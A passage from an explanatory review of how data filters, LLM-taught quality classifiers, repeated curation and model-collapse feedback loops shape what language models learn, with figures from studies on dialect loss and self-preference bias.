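A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran sentences from Common Crawl through four training-data filters and three guardrails, which are classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The blocklist used for C4 flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged transgender mentions more often. Filters may therefore remove this kind of text from a model's training data, and guardrails may then block it when the model writes it.

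These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The blocklist flagged 77% of the transgender mentions in that set, but this doesn't show how often a filter would delete such a mention from ordinary web text.

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students review 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. This is not a general error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed.

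### How the models change

Two studies from 2021 measured how filtering text affects the models trained on it. They used perplexity or loss, which show how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means the model predicts the text about as well as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens would.

Xu and colleagues applied four methods for reducing toxicity to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state during generation, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Another method lets developers choose how strongly to suppress toxic text. Without any suppression, perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African American Language as on equivalent tweets in mainstream English. At the strongest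 setting, it was about 400 times as high, which made the model practically useless for this variety.

Only one of the four methods trains the model further on non-toxic text, and the others act while it generates text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested filtering more directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They removed documents from C4 whose Perspective API score exceeded a threshold and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. The table shows how often Perspective classified at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt as toxic.

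| Documents removed | Documents kept | Toxic continuation, harmless prompt | Toxic continuation, toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Human raters confirmed that the models trained on filtered text wrote less toxic text. But the strictest filter made the model worse at predicting text in general, roughly to the level of a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. Its loss rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic.

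Filtering raised the loss more on tweets in African American Language than on tweets in mainstream English, widening an existing gap. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (with losses of 3.412 and 3.414), but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model did best on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss most on this text.

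Perspective's toxicity scores were a misleading measure of how well the filtering worked. After the strictest filtering, 30% of the model's continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". For models with strong toxicity reduction, human raters found most continuations with very high scores harmless. A developer who tightened the filter further to improve the scores might mainly remove more harmless text about minorities.

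Both studies used models that are small and old by the standards of 2026, so their figures may not apply to current ones. Filters have changed too. Some developers, including FineWeb-Edu's, now have a language model rate pages for educational value and train a quality filter on those ratings. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still warns that quality filters exclude some communities and minority dialects, but much of the research it cites for this is from 2020 to 2024. Despite their weaknesses, the tests by Deas and colleagues and by Stranisci and colleagues are better evidence that the problem has outlasted the early filters. Neither shows how much worse a large current model handles a dialect because of filtering.

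### What filtering gains

Lower toxicity is a benefit of filtering, as human ratings in the study by Welbl and colleagues show, but filtered models are also worse at recognising toxic text. Filtering can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data, and the resulting models resisted later attempts to restore that knowledge. The same paper reports less favourable evidence on filtering toxic text. Earlier studies had found that safety-trained models were sometimes easier to attack if their developers had first removed harmful text from the pretraining data. One proposed explanation is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it reliably.

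Quality filters mainly save computation. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of various sizes on each version for different lengths of time. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when computing power was low, but the best results at the highest level tested. They measured loss on three collections of relatively clean or educational text, so the pages that filters usually discard eventually helped even with the kind of writing that filters tend to keep.

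Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ computing operations, some 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest training runs. Below that scale, developers have a good reason to filter, especially in languages with less text available. In German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, high-quality selection consistently beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered one.

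These measurements capture little of what minority groups lose. Deas and colleagues point out that the benchmarks that developers use to choose their data are unlikely to contain African American Language. A filter that deletes all of it could therefore improve every benchmark score. Similarly, according to *FineVision* (2025), an earlier study found that keeping only images with English captions raised a model's scores on Western-centric benchmarks but made it perform worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

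Developers could keep more African American Language in the training data without having their chatbots write it. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. But a chatbot still has to understand users who write in African American Language. If it doesn't, they have to switch to mainstream English, and the text they produce with its help will contain less African American Language.

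## When language models teach the filters

Developers also use language models to train new filters, so one generation of models influences the text that the next one learns from. For example, Meta's Llama 3 graded the web pages used to train the FineWeb-Edu filter, and researchers have trained newer models on the text that this filter selected. No known study measures how much Llama 3's grades changed those newer models.

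### Copying a language model's grades

FineWeb is a public collection of web text with 15 trillion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how FineWeb's makers chose 1.3 trillion of these tokens, about 9%, for FineWeb-Edu. They had Llama 3 grade the educational value of 460,000 random pages on a scale from 0 to 5. Grading every page this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to predict the grades. An existing model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression estimates the grade from these numbers. The makers rounded the estimates to whole numbers and kept every page that scored at least 3.

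The grading instructions award one point for each of five criteria. Most concern content, such as whether a page would be useful in a primary school. But the second mentions disorganised and incoherent writing, and the fourth requires a clear and consistent style, so a page's style affects its grade by design.

The makers tested the classifier on 50,000 pages that they had held back. A page counted as correct if Llama 3 had given it at least a 3. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of selected pages that are correct with the share of correct pages that it selects, was 82%. If Llama 3 overrates some kind of page, a classifier that copies the mistake scores higher on this test than one that avoids it.

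Developers use the recipe because it improves test scores. In a comparison of models with 1.7 billion parameters, filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Models trained on the filtered data, FineWeb-Edu, were also better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, but those trained on all of FineWeb were better at predicting Reddit, 4chan and tweets in African American Language.

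Developers still use this recipe. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how the developers of a German language model for phones trained their own version of the classifier and then, to improve quality, rephrased pages that had come close to a high score. Nemotron-CC, a collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, contains 1.9 trillion machine-written tokens, produced mainly by rephrasing web pages. Rephrasing can increase the share of machine-written text in training data even if no filter favours such text.

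### Machine-written examples of good text

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes the classifier used to filter DCLM-Baseline, a collection that keeps about 1% of Common Crawl. The classifier was trained on examples rather than grades. It learned to tell 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 random web pages, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written by language models. The rest were questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with its highest-voted answer. The filter kept the top-scoring 10% of the pages that had survived earlier cleaning.

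Models trained on this selection averaged 41.0 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 37.5 when the good examples were a mix of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, similar to GPT-3's.

The team also checked whether the best filters match human judgement. Sixteen AI students and professors judged 499 documents. The filter that matched their judgements most closely, at about 82% on a scale where 50% is chance, worked by prompting a language model to judge whether a document was suitable for training. Models trained on the documents it selected averaged only about 28.5 on the benchmarks. Word-based classifiers matched human judgements less closely, at about 73%, but several of them led to averages above 31. A developer who picks filters by benchmark results may therefore pick one that is further from human judgement.

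Some of the benchmark advantage of DCLM's classifier could come from selecting pages that contain the test questions. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that when benchmark questions were hidden among ordinary web pages, the classifier ranked them especially high. However, scores did not fall when the DCLM team removed the overlaps it could find for two of the tests.

IBM's *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) goes further in its use of machine-written text. It combines DCLM's classifier with a new one. Of the new classifier's 200,000 good examples, 190,000 were textbooks, stories and articles written by the language model Mixtral, and the other 10,000 were web pages that a larger Mixtral model had graded highly. The filter is fairly mild, keeping about two-thirds of FineWeb's tokens.

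*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for image captions and web pages with images. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the filter's training text at four levels of quality. The lower levels contained deliberate errors or text that did not match the image.

| Filter | Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|
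| FineWeb-Edu | web pages with high grades from Llama 3 | web pages with low grades from Llama 3 |
| DCLM | 100,000 machine-written examples and about as many popular Reddit answers | random web pages |
| GneissWeb's own classifier | 190,000 machine-written texts and 10,000 web pages with high grades | web pages with low grades |
| Wang and colleagues | good text by Claude and 4,000 existing image captions | poor text by Claude |

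Whether a classifier taught by a language model favours machine-written text depends on the examples and grades it learns from. GneissWeb's classifier can separate most of its examples by recognising Mixtral's writing habits, because Mixtral's text appears only among the good ones. This shortcut would not work for the filter by Wang and colleagues, because Claude wrote nearly all the good examples and all the bad ones. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned only from web pages, so it would favour machine-written text only if Llama 3 graded such pages higher or if they resembled other pages with high grades.

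Language models also help to train moderation classifiers. GPT-3 wrote examples for OpenAI's 2022 classifier, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a language model helping to produce moderation labels. A developer can use the verdicts of OpenAI's open moderation models from 2025 as labels for a smaller and cheaper classifier. Moderation models can also help to prepare the training data for quality filters. Wang and colleagues ran Claude's text through Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, before they trained their quality filter on it.

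In terms of Hardt's theory, a teacher model that never changes supplies a stable signal, and its mistakes are stable too. If developers replace the teacher with a newer model trained on filtered text, the signal can change.

### What a quality filter selects

It seems obvious that a filter with machine-written examples of good text will select pages that resemble them. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is not quite what happens. They studied filters like DCLM's, which learn to tell good examples from ordinary web pages. If *p* is the share of some kind of text among the good examples and *q* its share on the web, a perfect classifier gives it the score

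*p* / (*p* + *q*).

Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while textbook exercises make up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The articles score 0.67 and the exercises 0.95, although the articles are five times as common among the good examples. A high score means that a kind of text is much more common among the good examples than on the web.

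The formula also suggests how such a filter would score machine-written text as its share of the web changes. In DCLM's recipe, this text makes up half of the good examples. If 1% of web pages were written in the same style, and the classifier recognised that style perfectly, those pages would score 0.98. If the share rose to 20% and developers retrained the classifier on recent pages, the score would fall to 0.71. Without retraining, the classifier would still give them 0.98. The 1% and 20% shares are invented, and the calculation does not apply to FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier predicts grades.

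Nait Saada and colleagues tested filters of varying strictness with five sets of good examples, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the selected pages. Stricter filters generally improved results on ARC's easier questions. But for four of the five sets, the models got better at predicting the good examples only up to a certain strictness, and then got worse. One of these four was OpenOrca, which consists largely of answers by GPT models. The models trained with its strictest filters predicted OpenOrca less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text did.

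In this experiment, machine-written examples did not lead the filter to select text that was more like them overall. Nait Saada and colleagues explain that the filter matches only the good examples that are least like the ordinary web. They divided another of the sets, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by score. Stricter filtering made the models better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one.

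The researchers also questioned whether the scores measure general quality. For comparison, they scrambled the word order of some documents. Training on less scrambled text mostly made models better even at predicting more scrambled text, as one would expect if the cleaner text were easier to learn from. Training on pages with high filter scores brought no such general improvement on pages with low scores. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the scores are closer to a measure of style or subject matter, and that these filters help mainly by removing bad pages.

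In one of their experiments, they trained a second filter using the 20% of pages that a first filter scored highest as the good examples. A model trained on the second filter's top 1% reached an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the first filter's selection. The second filter was much stricter, which may explain the gain, but such results give developers a reason to train new filters on the output of old ones.

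### Rewriting web pages as encyclopedia articles

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether a page's style can change a filter's decision. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and instructed the language model Qwen 2.5 to rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia, keep all the facts, add no new ones and change the length by no more than 10%. Three classifiers that predict educational value, trained on grades from different language models, then scored both versions.

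| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that pass only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column comes from the paper's results section and uses a threshold of 3. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, which is closer to the figure for NemoCurator Mixtral, so the two classifiers may be mixed up in the abstract.

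Even 6% is a lot for a filter this strict. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If it keeps a similar share of pages, and rewriting causes few pages to fail, rewriting all of FineWeb would increase the number of pages that pass by more than half.

Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers tested. One of their examples is a customer's enthusiastic review of a tea with chocolate chips. The rewritten version calls the customer "a user" and has a heading, but adds no new information. Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu rounds to 3. A page about teaching binary code, which already scored 4.17, hardly changed.

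To find out whether the small classifiers or their teacher, Llama 3.1, caused the problem, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students grade 100 documents by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, with three students for each document. The students' grades were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama's, so part of the problem probably comes from the teacher. But the researchers picked documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary web pages. The average also doesn't show whether Llama overrates machine-written text more than human text.

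The main difficulty is that a language model did all the rewriting, so every rewritten page differs from the original in authorship as well as style, and often has a tidier layout too. To separate these influences, researchers could have the same model rewrite the pages as casual forum posts, and have people rewrite some of them as encyclopedia articles. If the encyclopedia articles scored higher whether the model or a person wrote them, and the forum posts did not, style would be the cause.

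### Models' preference for their own output

A filter could also favour machine-written text because it learned from a language model that does. Several studies have found that language models rate their own output higher than other models' output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests did not separate this bias from real differences in quality, because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right.

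Later tests that try to correct for such differences have produced conflicting results. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that grade by a list of criteria, much as Llama 3 did for FineWeb-Edu. The bias remained when the study compared only highly predictable outputs, a test of whether models may favour their own text because they find it predictable. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, the bias was 1.48 for programming problems and a barely noticeable 1.03 for health questions. For programming, it reached 1.88 when the judge recognised the output as its own.

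In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models judged selections made by themselves and by other models, so the judges could not identify the author by writing style. Self-preference was no longer significant after correcting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Labels naming the judge or another model as the author did affect the grades. Web pages rarely carry such labels, so this effect probably matters little for filters.

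A general preference for machine-written text would matter more than a model's preference for its own, because the web contains the output of many models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examines results from an earlier study of "AI–AI bias", finds that models share this general preference but show no detectable extra preference for their own text. If the same holds when models grade web pages, a filter trained on Llama's grades would also favour text by Qwen or Claude. This is an extrapolation, because choosing between two texts is a different task from grading a single page by fixed criteria.

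### Model-written comments under standard filters

A more direct test is to put human and machine-written text through the same filters. For *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), Tripto, Zhang and colleagues collected more than a million YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were common. They then had 35 language models write comments on the same videos. In some versions, they gave the models a theme or tone drawn from the human comments, such as technical comparisons or short jokes.

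Single comments are too short for these filters, so the researchers joined them into longer documents. They then removed near-duplicates, hard-to-read text, text with unusual characters and text that was unusually easy or hard for a small language model to predict. The filters removed the least from the human comments and the comments by several models with assigned themes. They removed more of the other machine-written comments, which Tripto and colleagues attribute to the lower diversity of those comments.

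The models with assigned themes may have done well partly because their text was prepared in shorter documents. The target length was about 200 words for human comments and for models without themes, but only 40 words for models with themes, and length can affect tests of readability, predictability and similarity. Human comments did better than those by models without themes, which is a fairer comparison because both had the same target length.

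Tripto and colleagues also scored the documents with NemoCurator Nemotron, one of the classifiers that gave higher scores to encyclopedic rewrites. It gave human and machine-written comments similar scores. This is weak evidence that machine authorship alone does not raise a text's score, at least when the model imitates casual comments. Nearly all the comments scored near the bottom of the scale, where a small advantage would be hard to see. A second classifier, for general document quality, put most comments that models wrote without themes in the middle category, and spread human comments more widely across low, medium and high.

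The claim that filters favour machine-written text is therefore only partly supported. Three educational classifiers gave higher scores to encyclopedic rewrites by one model, but none of these studies compares human and machine-written pages with the same content and style. For casual comments, the evidence suggests that machine-written text has no advantage, or even a disadvantage. Whether filters favour machine authorship or only a certain style may matter less in practice, because chatbots often answer questions in the tidy, explanatory prose that educational classifiers reward. Such a filter could admit a growing amount of machine-written text without detecting who wrote it.

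## Repeated filtering against a fixed standard

Most of the studies so far measure a single round of filtering. If the next model learns from the filtered text and its output goes through the same filter, a small difference in pass rates compounds. The evidence comes from calculations, theorems and small experiments in which researchers retrain models on their own output. It covers how the selected text affects the next model, and mostly leaves out how people react.

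Suppose 10% of text is in style B, and a filter passes 80% of the text in style B and 95% of the rest. Out of 1,000 texts, 80 in style B and 855 others get through, so B's share drops to 8.6%. A model trains on these texts and writes the next 1,000, which go through the same filter. Each round multiplies the odds of B (the amount of B divided by the amount of everything else) by 0.80/0.95, or 0.842. After five rounds B makes up about 4.5% of the text, and after ten rounds about 2.0%.

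Ten rounds of this mild filter change the mix as much as one very strict filter that passes 11% of B and 60% of the rest. But the mild filter blocks only 6.5% of the text in the first round, and this falls to 5.3% after ten rounds because less of B is left. The mild filter's pass rates for B and the rest also differ by less than some real filters' do, such as the rates Deas and colleagues measured for C4's blocklist.

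The calculation assumes that each model reproduces the filtered mix exactly, that the pass rates never change, that nobody rewrites B to get it past the filter, and that all new text comes from the latest model. The last assumption is the least realistic, since people also keep producing new text.

### Adding fresh text

Suppose instead that 30% of the training text in each round is fresh and has the original mix, with 10% in style B. The other 70% is filtered output from the previous model. If the fresh text skips the filter, B's share *s* stops changing when

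*s* = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.80*s* / (0.80*s* + 0.95(1 − *s*)).

The solution is about 7.4%, and after five rounds B is already down to 7.6%. If the fresh text is instead mixed with the model's output before filtering, B still settles at about 7.4% of the mix, but the filter then lowers it to about 6.3% of the text that passes.

Fresh text therefore stops the decline but does not restore the original mix. A later section covers how much fresh text a developer needs.

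### Curation as preference optimisation

A filter with fixed pass rates is a simple form of curation, in which people or a classifier select some of a model's outputs for later training. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the general effects of repeated curation in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. One of their examples is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users picked to see at a higher resolution.

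In one mathematical model, the generator produces *K* outputs and a person picks one. The chance of picking output *x* is proportional to e^*r*(*x*), where the reward *r*(*x*) measures how much people like *x*. The next generator trains on the picked outputs.

In the example, let e^*r* be 0.80 for style B and 0.95 for everything else. A person who compares one text of each kind then picks B 46% of the time. In the first round, choosing between two texts multiplies the odds of B by 0.915, and choosing among four multiplies them by 0.877. The factor approaches 0.842 as *K* grows. Choosing among fewer texts has a weaker effect because the texts are often all of the same kind, and picking one of them doesn't change the mix.

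For very large *K*, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^*r*(*x*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After *t* rounds, the probability of *x* is proportional to

*p*₀(*x*) × e^(*t* × *r*(*x*)),

where *p*₀ is the first model's distribution.

This has the same form as the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard kind of reward training for chatbots. In RLHF, the developer maximises the average reward, estimated from people's choices, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution is from the old one. The best model gives *x* a probability proportional to *p*₀(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)/β). Ten rounds of curation therefore have the same effect as RLHF with β at 0.1. A developer who only trains on popular outputs, without estimating any reward or seeing the rejected outputs, still optimises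 people's preferences.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that for any *K* of at least 2, the average of e^*r* rises in each round by at least

((*K* − 1)/*K*) × (variance of e^*r*) / (maximum of e^*r*).

The reward keeps rising as long as the model produces some outputs that people like less than others. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to each other. In the example, B disappears and all the styles that pass 95% of the time keep their relative shares.

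This limit can take many rounds to reach. If one rare style passed 96% of the time, it would eventually displace everything else, but it would need about 660 rounds to grow from 0.1% of the text to half. A developer might train only a handful of model generations, so the speed of the change matters more than the limit.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows which mixes are stable under a given preference, and also models preferences that change with exposure. Without fresh data, a mix stays the same exactly when everything in it has the same reward. A collection written entirely in style B would be stable too, because the filter would remove a fifth of it and what remained would still be all style B.

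### Images of aeroplanes and confident classifiers

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, including aeroplanes. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced 50,000 images, a simulated user selected 2,500 by repeated choices, and the generator trained on the selection. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an aeroplane, the generator eventually produced almost only aeroplanes.

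In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whichever class it chose. This reward isn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more and more unequal. This result is more relevant than the first to acceptability classifiers, which also aren't designed to prefer one group's writing but can score it higher.

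The researchers then trained on two parts real images to one part selected images. The proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. The theory predicts both results. With reference data in every round, the average of e^*r* stays above its level in the reference data. The model can also move only a limited distance from that data, though the proof covers only the case where selected outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training set. The reference data can even come from the first model, in which case later models stay close to that model and keep any bias it had.

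### When the preference is the right one

Repeated selection can be beneficial. If style B consists of threats, the developer wants the drop from 10% to 2% and gets it without further human ratings. In Riis's mathematical model of public text, the outcome also depends on what publication rewards. The text becomes shallow, meaning that looking further ahead no longer helps a writer, if publication merely reflects what is already common, but deeper structure survives if publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty.

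The reward in these theorems is whatever the people or classifiers selecting the text respond to, including their mistakes. If B is friendly slang that raters misread, filtering removes it by the same arithmetic. The preferences can also come from very few people. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of LAION-Aesthetics, a set of images selected by a model of human taste. That model learned from ratings in another dataset, whose raters, according to its documentation, were not very diverse.

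Filters with different standards can preserve variety. Suppose two sites each supply half of the training text. One passes 80% of B and 95% of the rest, and the other does the reverse. B grows from 10% to 10.1% of the text in the first round and continues towards half. This works because each site supplies a fixed amount, so the other site can't reduce the share supplied by the site that favours B. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies curation by people with competing preferences, and tests it on image generators and on a language model whose curators disagree about how long a text should be.

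Curators can also act in bad faith. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work that found malicious choices can disrupt a model's alignment with people's preferences.

### Two models that learn from each other

Zhang and colleagues show that even honest curation can backfire when two models train on each other's output. In their theory, each model trains on a mixture of real data, unselected model output and curated output, and the output may come from either model. They define a model's alignment as its average reward on a separate set of test inputs. Under conditions much like those of Perdomo and colleagues, both models settle at a stable point. Zhang and colleagues ask whether increasing one model's share of curated data raises its alignment at that point.

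An invented example shows how curation could lower the very quality it selects for. Suppose the people who curate a chatbot's replies favour polite ones, which also happen to be short. Their choices make the chatbot one unit politer and one unit briefer. A second model learns only the brevity, which makes its own replies 1.5 units ruder. The chatbot also trains on those replies and picks up the rudeness. Although every curator chose the polite reply, the chatbot ends up half a unit ruder than it would have been without curation.

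The general condition compares two directions in which the curated model's parameters could move. Let *g* be the direction that raises its alignment fastest, and *c* the direction in which the curated data alone would push it. A matrix *S* describes how a push changes once its effects have passed through the other model and back. If *h* is the share of curated data, the effect of increasing it slightly is

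*g* · (*Sc*) / (1 − *h*).

More curation helps if this quantity is positive and harms if it is negative. For a single model whose curators select for what the test rewards, *g* and *c* point in almost the same direction, so curation helps. With two models, the curated data may include output from the other model, which can turn *c* away from *g*. The matrix *S* can also reverse a push that started in a good direction.

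Zhang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for curation to help. The cosine of the angle between *g* and *c*, which is 1 when they point the same way, must exceed

1 / √(1 + *m*²τ²).

Here *m* is the smallest effect, measured in the direction of the push, that any push of size 1 can have under *S*, and τ gets smaller as the data becomes more sensitive to the two models. When *m* and τ are small, the threshold is close to 1, so curation is guaranteed to help only if it points almost exactly in the direction of the test reward. Below the threshold, curation may help or do harm.

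The paper illustrates a reversal with a caption writer and an image generator. The angle between *g* and *c* is 45°, yet more curation lowers the caption writer's reward. The example is flawed because retraining would never reach its stable point. With the paper's numbers, one part of any deviation from that point grows by a factor of 1.64 each time it passes through both models. A larger simulation, with 24 parameters per model, is more convincing. In it, curating one model always pushed both in a helpful direction at first, but when the two were strongly linked, more curation of that model lowered the other's alignment.

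The researchers also trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one with simulated users who preferred warm colours and one with simulated users who preferred cool colours. Each generator trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real and half curated. The researchers then gave the warm-colour model 2,000 more curated images per round, raising its curated share from 50% to 60%. This increased the model's reward when no more than 30% of the generated images it trained on came from the other model. In a setting with a larger share, it reduced the warm-colour model's reward and increased the other model's. When the two models were very strongly linked, neither produced many images that its users liked, and the extra curation made little difference.

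The last experiment used two small language models, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts. Each trained only on the other's kind of material. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but their scores on each other's inputs improved. A developer who tests a model only on its intended task could therefore miss how much another model has influenced it.

These experiments deliberately used conflicting preferences or mismatched tasks. Comment sections and chatbots do exchange text under different standards, but nobody has measured how strongly they are linked, so it is unknown whether real curation is close to the point where it backfires.

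### Models that exaggerate their training data

The calculation for style B assumes that each model reproduces its training mix exactly. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) examines what happens when a model doesn't. Its hypothetical example is a photo collection with twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the likelier label calls everybody a nurse. If people post its labels online and the next model trains on them, doctors disappear from the data even though no filter removes them. A model that picks labels at random in proportion to the training data keeps the ratio at two to one.

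In their theory, each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model. A model is calibrated, in their sense, to the extent that the bias of its output matches the bias of its training data. If the two never differ by more than δ, and the difference doesn't grow with more data, the total bias can never exceed the original by more than

((*m* + *k*)/*m*) × δ.

With a δ of one percentage point and 80% of new labels from the model, the limit is five points, however many rounds follow.

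The experimental results matched this where calibration was good. In a set of images where half showed dogs, the share that the models labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. On photographs of activities associated mainly with women in the dataset, the first model was already badly calibrated, predicting "female" for 90% of people when about 70% had that label. After 16 rounds with models supplying 80% of new labels, the share predicted "female" was 97%. In categories with mostly male labels, the share predicted "male" rose.

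Taori and Hashimoto also had GPT-2 complete sentences from the web, many of them toxic. They compared sampling from the likely next words with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetition in this experiment, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Toxicity stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, compared with 23% in the original data. The experiment used no filter, so a decline in toxicity between model generations does not prove that a filter caused it.

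Exaggeration can add to the effect of filtering. If each model in the first example wrote style B at odds 5% lower than in its training text, the odds would be multiplied by 0.80 in each round, and B would fall to 1.2% after ten rounds instead of 2.0%.

### Selection and model collapse

Researchers often use "model collapse" for any loss of variety when models train on model output, but in a narrower sense it means the loss caused by sampling error. Each model learns from a limited number of texts, and rare kinds of text can be missing from them by chance. If one text in 10,000 is of some kind, a random sample of 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. A model trained on that sample may never produce that kind, and then later models trained on its output can't learn it either. Riis calls this gradual loss of rare forms through unfiltered reuse "drift" and distinguishes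 it from selection by publication, ranking and verification.

Larger samples reduce drift but not selection. With 10,000 texts per round, chance typically moves style B's share by about one percentage point, up or down, over ten rounds. With a million texts per round, chance moves the share by about a tenth of a point. The filter lowers B's share by eight points in both cases.

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, ran an early experiment without a filter. They trained a small language model on 10,000 true logical expressions, such as "not (True and False)". They then used it to generate 10,000 new expressions, trained a new model from scratch on those, and continued this way for 50 generations. They measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another. By generation 39, the model produced only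 one expression.

Other ways of assembling the data slowed the decline. Diversity fell by 68% when a tenth of the dataset was replaced in each generation. When the dataset kept growing instead, diversity fell by 22% if a tenth of the additions were fresh and by about 11% if a quarter were. Most of these figures come from single runs.

The loop also amplified whatever was most common, whether or not it was true. About 80% of the first model's expressions were true, and by generation 6 all of them were. When the researchers started with only false expressions, the output became entirely false.

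Five runs started with equal numbers of true and false expressions. Within ten generations, two had shifted towards true expressions and one towards false ones, while two stayed balanced. A filter that preferred true expressions would have pushed all five towards true expressions.

Sampling error and the temperature setting both contribute to the decline in this experiment. Briesch and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words even more likely. If a model chooses between two words with odds of 2 to 1, this setting changes the odds to about 2.4 to 1. Even with unlimited data, if every new model learned the new odds exactly and applied the same setting, the odds would reach 8 to 1 after five rounds and more than 600 to 1 after ten.

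| Cause of the loss | What becomes rarer | Do larger samples help? | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or curation | content with lower pass rates or rewards | no | change in the same direction |
| Favouring likely outputs | content that is already less common | no | mostly favour the initial majority |
| Sampling error | any content by chance, with rare kinds most at risk | yes | change in different directions |

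Fresh data counteracts all three. But collecting more model-written text when variety declines slows only the loss from sampling error.

### Political leaning in news articles

A more recent experiment looked at bias in larger language models. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, had models continue news articles and then trained them on the continuations. A classifier judged whether each continuation leaned left or right. Articles from left-leaning outlets served as the disadvantaged group, on the theory that people use a model less if it serves them badly. To imitate this, the researchers lowered that group's share of the prompts from 40% to 22% over three generations. (One passage in the paper gives the starting numbers the other way round.)

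The table shows the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's continuations that were right-leaning. The test articles were split evenly between left and right. The researchers either continued training the previous model or restarted from the original one.

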